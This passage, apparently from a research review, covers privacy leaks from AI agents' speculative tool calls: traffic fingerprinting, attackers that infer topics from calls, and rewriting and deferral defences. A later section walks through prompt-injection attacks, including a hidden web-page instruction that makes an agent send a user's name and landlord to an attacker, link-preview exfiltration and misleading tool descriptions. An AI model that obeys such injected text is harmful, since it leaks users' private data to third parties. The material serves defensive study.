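The network watcher's 4% is close to the 3.3% expected from guessing, but Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) learned much more from encrypted traffic in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. Their system, AgentPrint, monitors the connection between a user and an agent on OpenAI's servers. It divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network trained on labelled recordings.

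Agents leave recognisable patterns. For example, an agent that makes images sends some text, pauses and then produces a large burst of data. AgentPrint identified which of 50 known agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866. The median score stayed above 0.80 when users could also choose agents that the system had not been trained to recognise.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then used the agents a person had chosen over time to guess that person's occupation from 12 broad groups. With three guesses, they were right for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations well suited to language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. When they used the preferred agents of 49 real people, they were right 69.1% of the time. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

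The two studies asked different questions of different connections:

| | AgentPrint | Network test in *Ghost Tool Calls* |
|---|---|---|
| Connection watched | User to agent | Agent to tools |
| What the attacker had to name | One of 50 agents | One of 30 topics |
| Preparation | Training on labelled traffic from the same agents | None reported |
| What distinguished the cases | Each agent's own pattern of text, pauses and files | Only the topic, with the same five tools throughout |

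AgentPrint has no access to the tool calls, because they leave from OpenAI's servers. Rewriting an early search would therefore not help hide which agent the user chose. Holding calls or answering them locally would change the pauses in the traffic, so an attacker might have to retrain the system, but nobody seems to have tested this.

On the agent-to-tools connection, an observer learns most from the names of the sites. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, an attacker who saw only site names scored 0.415 for reconstructing the user's request, as judged by a language model. Seeing full web addresses raised the score to 0.600. Adding only timing to the site names gave a score of 0.455, but it lowered the score for matching the request's purpose from 0.770 to 0.725.

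This helps explain the 4%. When the test by Mohammadi and colleagues used neutral host names, an observer could learn little from timing and size beyond which tool the agent had called. Some network observers can also read the calls themselves. Li and Xu point out that a company's proxy may decrypt its employees' traffic, which exposes the same arguments that the provider receives.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, notes that traffic analysis requires a capture point on the network and trained models for each agent and provider, and still gives only a probable answer. It also cites Whisper Leak, an attack that inferred the topics of prompts to 28 language models from packet sizes and timing. An agent that runs on the user's machine but calls a remote model could leak the topic of its prompts this way before it calls any tool.

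### What the attacker already knows

Mohammadi and colleagues gave the same records of 30 tasks to six attackers. These rates are again averages over the twelve policies:

| Attacker | What it had to work with | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | List of topics | 0.061 |
| TF-IDF, which gives rarer words more weight | List of topics | 0.078 |
| GPT-4o-mini | List of topics | 0.219 |
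| Claude Haiku 4.5 | List of topics | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | List of topics | 0.327 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | Labelled examples of the calls | 0.650 |

Word matching did only slightly better than guessing, because the calls rarely use the same words as the topic's name. Language models can still link the calls to a topic, and even the weakest of the three named a third of the topics under unrestricted speculation, compared with 3% under rewriting and none with a local substitute. The defences ranked in the same order against every model.

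The classifier's score of 0.650 measures how well an attacker can identify a request's topic after seeing almost the same request with the answer attached, not how well it would recognise a new one. The 30 tasks had 30 different topics, and a classifier can only name a topic it has seen in training, so its training examples must have included the same task under other policies, where many of the calls were identical or nearly so.

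Providers may sometimes have private labelled records from a real deployment. People ask popular agents similar questions, and a provider could learn the reasons behind some of those questions from what the users buy or do next. The paper lists attackers with such records among those it didn't test, along with human analysts and small open-weight models.

A better model can also find leaks that a weaker one misses. Gurung and colleagues trained a research agent to write less revealing queries, using one language model to teach it what counted as a leak. That model found leaks in 7.3% of 100 test tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no part in the training, found them in 14.3%. Opus also judged its own guesses, so some of the difference may reflect more generous marking. Even so, a provider that keeps its records can analyse them again with a later model, and the agent can't change the queries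 it has already sent.

### What a list of topics does to the score

In most of these tests, the attacker chose from a fixed list. Lucky guesses explain little of its success. With *N* topics and a recovery rate of *R*, the rate adjusted for chance is

(R − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

In the run of 150 tasks with fresh guesses, this lowered the result for unrestricted speculation only from 0.184 to 0.179.

The list helps mainly because the attacker then knows what to look for. Without a list, Opus scored 0.13 on the 30 tasks when the scoring accepted answers close in meaning, but only 0.027 when an answer had to share most of its words with the correct label. On the 150 tasks, the more lenient scoring gave 0.065. These figures are lower limits, since an attacker can understand the situation but describe it in words that the scoring misses.

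A short list has the opposite effect. With only ten unrelated alternatives, the attacker was right at least 90% of the time under unrestricted speculation, because it only had to tell an illness from something like debt, rather than from another illness. An attacker can also narrow down the answer without identifying it. On the 150 tasks, counting the attacker's top few guesses rather than just the first raised the average rate from 0.07 to 0.20.

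Wrong guesses can also carry information if the attacker makes the same mistake whenever a certain topic comes up. *Normalised mutual information* measures this on a scale from 0, where the guesses are unrelated to the topic, to 1, where they determine it. The score was 0.64 with unrestricted speculation, 0.24 with rewriting and 0 with a local substitute. Rewriting may therefore reveal more about the topic than its low recovery rate suggests, although this measure tends to be above 0 when there are many topics and few guesses for each.

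Giving the attacker a list of possible topics can also create false suspicions. In an early version of the AgentDojo test, the attacker could not answer "none", so it had to assign a sensitive topic to every neutral user, even when rewriting had left only generic words. Adding "none" as an option cut false suspicions under rewriting from 100% to 6%.

### An attacker who knows the defence

None of these attackers knew how the defence worked. Studies of other kinds of text suggest what an attacker could gain from knowing this, but we can only infer the effect on speculative calls.

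*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) sets out the best possible attack on a rewriter, word by word. Given a rewritten word *y*, the attacker picks the original *x* that makes this as large as possible:

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) / Pr(y)

Here Pr(y | x) is how often the rewriter turns *x* into *y*, Pr(x) is how common *x* is to begin with, and Pr(y) is how common *y* is overall.

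The same reasoning applies to whole queries. Suppose a rewriter turns every search about apartments, evictions and repairs into "housing information", and these topics make up 60%, 30% and 10% of such searches. An attacker who knows these shares will guess apartments and be right 60% of the time. Knowing how the rewriter works doesn't improve the guess, because all three topics produce the same output. But if the rewriter used "tenant support" only for evictions, that phrase would reveal the topic, even though it sounds vague. A rewriter should therefore have few outputs, each covering many queries.

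An attacker may be able to recover disguised text from examples, without working out the probabilities. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attacker who knows the method used to disguise a text and has similar texts. The attacker shows a language model several disguised texts beside their originals, then asks it to restore the target text. Anyone who can install an agent could collect such pairs by typing in queries and recording what the agent sends.

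This attack works less well against deferral and local substitutes, because neither sends anything from an abandoned call that an attacker could restore. The attacker can still observe the pattern of the calls that do go out.

### Learning from which calls arrive late

If a runtime holds only the calls it labels sensitive, a late arrival suggests that the call is sensitive. Suppose one search in ten is sensitive, and the runtime holds 90% of the sensitive searches and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 committed searches, 90 sensitive and 45 harmless ones arrive late. An observer who can recognise the delay knows that a late search has a two-in-three chance of being sensitive, compared with one in ten for all searches.

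The search provider learns little from the timing, because it receives the full text of the committed search anyway. A network watcher who can't read the text, or a provider that receives a rewritten query, can learn more. The observer needs something to compare the timing with, such as another call from the same turn. Holding every outside call removes the clue but slows the agent further.

The nearest published test concerns speculative decoding. When the small model's draft is right, several tokens arrive together, so an observer can tell from the sizes of encrypted packets which guesses were correct. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) used this pattern to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With little randomness in the model's answers, the attack succeeded 78–100% of the time, depending on the decoding method. With more randomness,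 it succeeded 24–99.6% of the time, compared with 2% expected by chance.

An agent's tool calls could form a similar pattern. If a slightly different search soon follows an early one, the early one was probably a wrong guess. But a task has only about eight early calls, far fewer than the tokens in a typical answer, so an attacker gets less data from each task. Wei and colleagues suggest padding packets and sending tokens in groups. A runtime could similarly release held calls at fixed intervals, which would add to the delay.

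### Linking calls across sessions and providers

The recovery rate is based on an attacker who can link calls to all providers within a task, whereas a single company sees only its own. But this attacker carries nothing over from one task to the next, while a real provider may have months of calls from the same account. Gurung and colleagues likewise gave their observer one task at a time.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* tests how much an attacker can infer by linking a user's sessions. The researchers invented users with 32 traits each and wrote prompts that reflected only five of those traits. An attacker then inferred the traits from the sites an agent visited. After three sessions, the attacker had closely inferred 6–10 traits for most users. After seven, it was usually 12–14, and as many as 19 for a few users.

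Rewriting could slow this process without stopping it. One query for "housing information" reveals little, but if the same account asks for housing, legal and money advice in the same week, the combination suggests a tenant in trouble. A rewriter that checks each call separately would not flag any of them. A budget on sensitive calls would help only if it carried over from one task to the next, but the contract in *Ghost Tool Calls* resets it for each task.

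Companies that see different parts of a user's life could learn more by sharing records. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant preparing an expense report. It finds a restaurant receipt, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card and an earlier search about non-compete agreements, and concludes that the user has interviewed with a competitor.

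In tests of six models, the assistants revealed or privately drew such conclusions in an average of 62% of cases. The assistants combined the records themselves, with no outside attacker. An agent that speculates might act on such a conclusion by searching early for employment lawyers, which would reveal its guess to a search company that had none of the original records.

### Steering what the agent predicts

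The observer described so far only watches. An attacker who can also put text in front of the agent may be able to choose which early calls the agent makes.

In a 2026 post on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*, Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compares this with the Spectre attacks on processors. In a Spectre attack, the attacker trains the processor's predictor to expect a certain path, then supplies an input that triggers the wrong guess. A malicious prompt can likewise steer an agent towards actions it later abandons, leaving traces the attacker can use. Sethumadhavan adds that a processor's wrong guess lasts nanoseconds, while an agent's can last seconds or minutes, so more information can leak.

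A Spectre attacker has to infer the secret from tiny differences in timing, but someone attacking an agent may own the server that receives the call and can read the secret directly. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to send a query with the user's name and landlord to an address the attacker controls. The predictor writes this call, and the runtime sends it. The main model then reads the page more carefully, recognises the trick and rejects the call, but the attacker already has both details. A test that counts only committed calls would wrongly record this as a successful defence.

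Other work supports each step of the attack, though nobody seems to have tested the whole attack on a speculating agent. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that injected text can influence which tool a model picks and the arguments it supplies. The guess may also be easier to manipulate than the decision, because it often comes from a smaller model or from reasoning that has barely begun. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in servers that accept a small model's drafts too readily. Their resistance to attack can fall quickly while their answers remain about as useful.

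Some attacks might work without fooling a language model. PASTE predicts that an agent will open the first address in its search results, so the owner of a highly ranked page could receive early visits from agents that never choose to read it. A tool's provider could also attract calls by writing a misleading description. *SPA* (2026) notes that such descriptions can bias a planner towards a malicious tool before the agent has seen any of the tool's output. If a provider described its loan service as useful for "any question about housing", a speculating agent might send it queries about leases that the agent would later discard.

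Messaging apps can leak private data by making a request before the user chooses to. In a known attack, injected text makes an agent write a link with private data in its address, and the attacker receives the data if the user clicks. PromptArmor, a security firm, explains that apps such as Slack and Telegram may fetch a preview of the link as soon as the message appears, which sends the data to the attacker without a click.

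OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same underlying problem, that websites commonly log the addresses people request. The company's defence checks whether a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. If it would, *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The check also covers searches by OpenAI's research agent. It suits speculative calls because it runs before a request is sent, but an agent that makes eight guesses per task can't ask the user about each one, so it would have to hold or block them.

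The confidence threshold in deferral may be weak against this kind of attack. The planner reads the injected text before estimating how likely it is to need a call, so an attacker can try to raise that estimate by writing that the call is essential. A strict list of allowed destinations is harder to bypass this way. Information-flow control did little against ordinary ghost calls, but it suits this case better because it tracks whether untrusted text influenced a call. The runtime would have to apply it to the predictor's calls as well as the main model's.

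Sethumadhavan doubts that companies will fix such hidden traces without pressure. Users complain about corrupted files, but they can't see a stray network request, and the model company, the agent's developer and the maker of the runtime can each say that fixing it is someone else's job. Eight years after Spectre became public, processor makers still have not fully eliminated that class of leak, partly because the known solutions reduce speed.

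### The company that runs the model

A company that runs a remote planner sees the conversation and the candidate calls before any of these defences act. Like Mohammadi and colleagues, Li and Xu don't count this company as an attacker. A recovery rate of zero for a local substitute therefore means only that the tool providers learned nothing, and a company running a remote planner may still have seen the sensitive arguments.

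Speculation may add little to what the model company knows, since it already has the conversation the model guessed from. But the company also receives those guesses in writing, including ones about debt or illness that the user never mentioned. A local substitute can also give the company new information. If the runtime answers a calendar look-up locally and adds the result to the next prompt, the model company receives the calendar entry, though the tool provider does not.

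A separate predictor can add another observer. If different companies run the main model and the predictor, as they could in the simple design by Nichols and colleagues, the predictor's company receives the whole conversation only because the agent speculates. The recovery rates don't include this disclosure, which could easily reveal more than a few stray searches would. Running the predictor on the user's own machine avoids it, and small models are the easiest to run there.

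Tokenising can hide names and account numbers from a model company, but the company still receives the user's request because the model needs it to respond. Running the main model locally as well would keep the conversation from the company, but the agent's searches would still go to outside providers, and the names of the sites it visits would still be visible on the network. The agents in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* were meant for this kind of local use.
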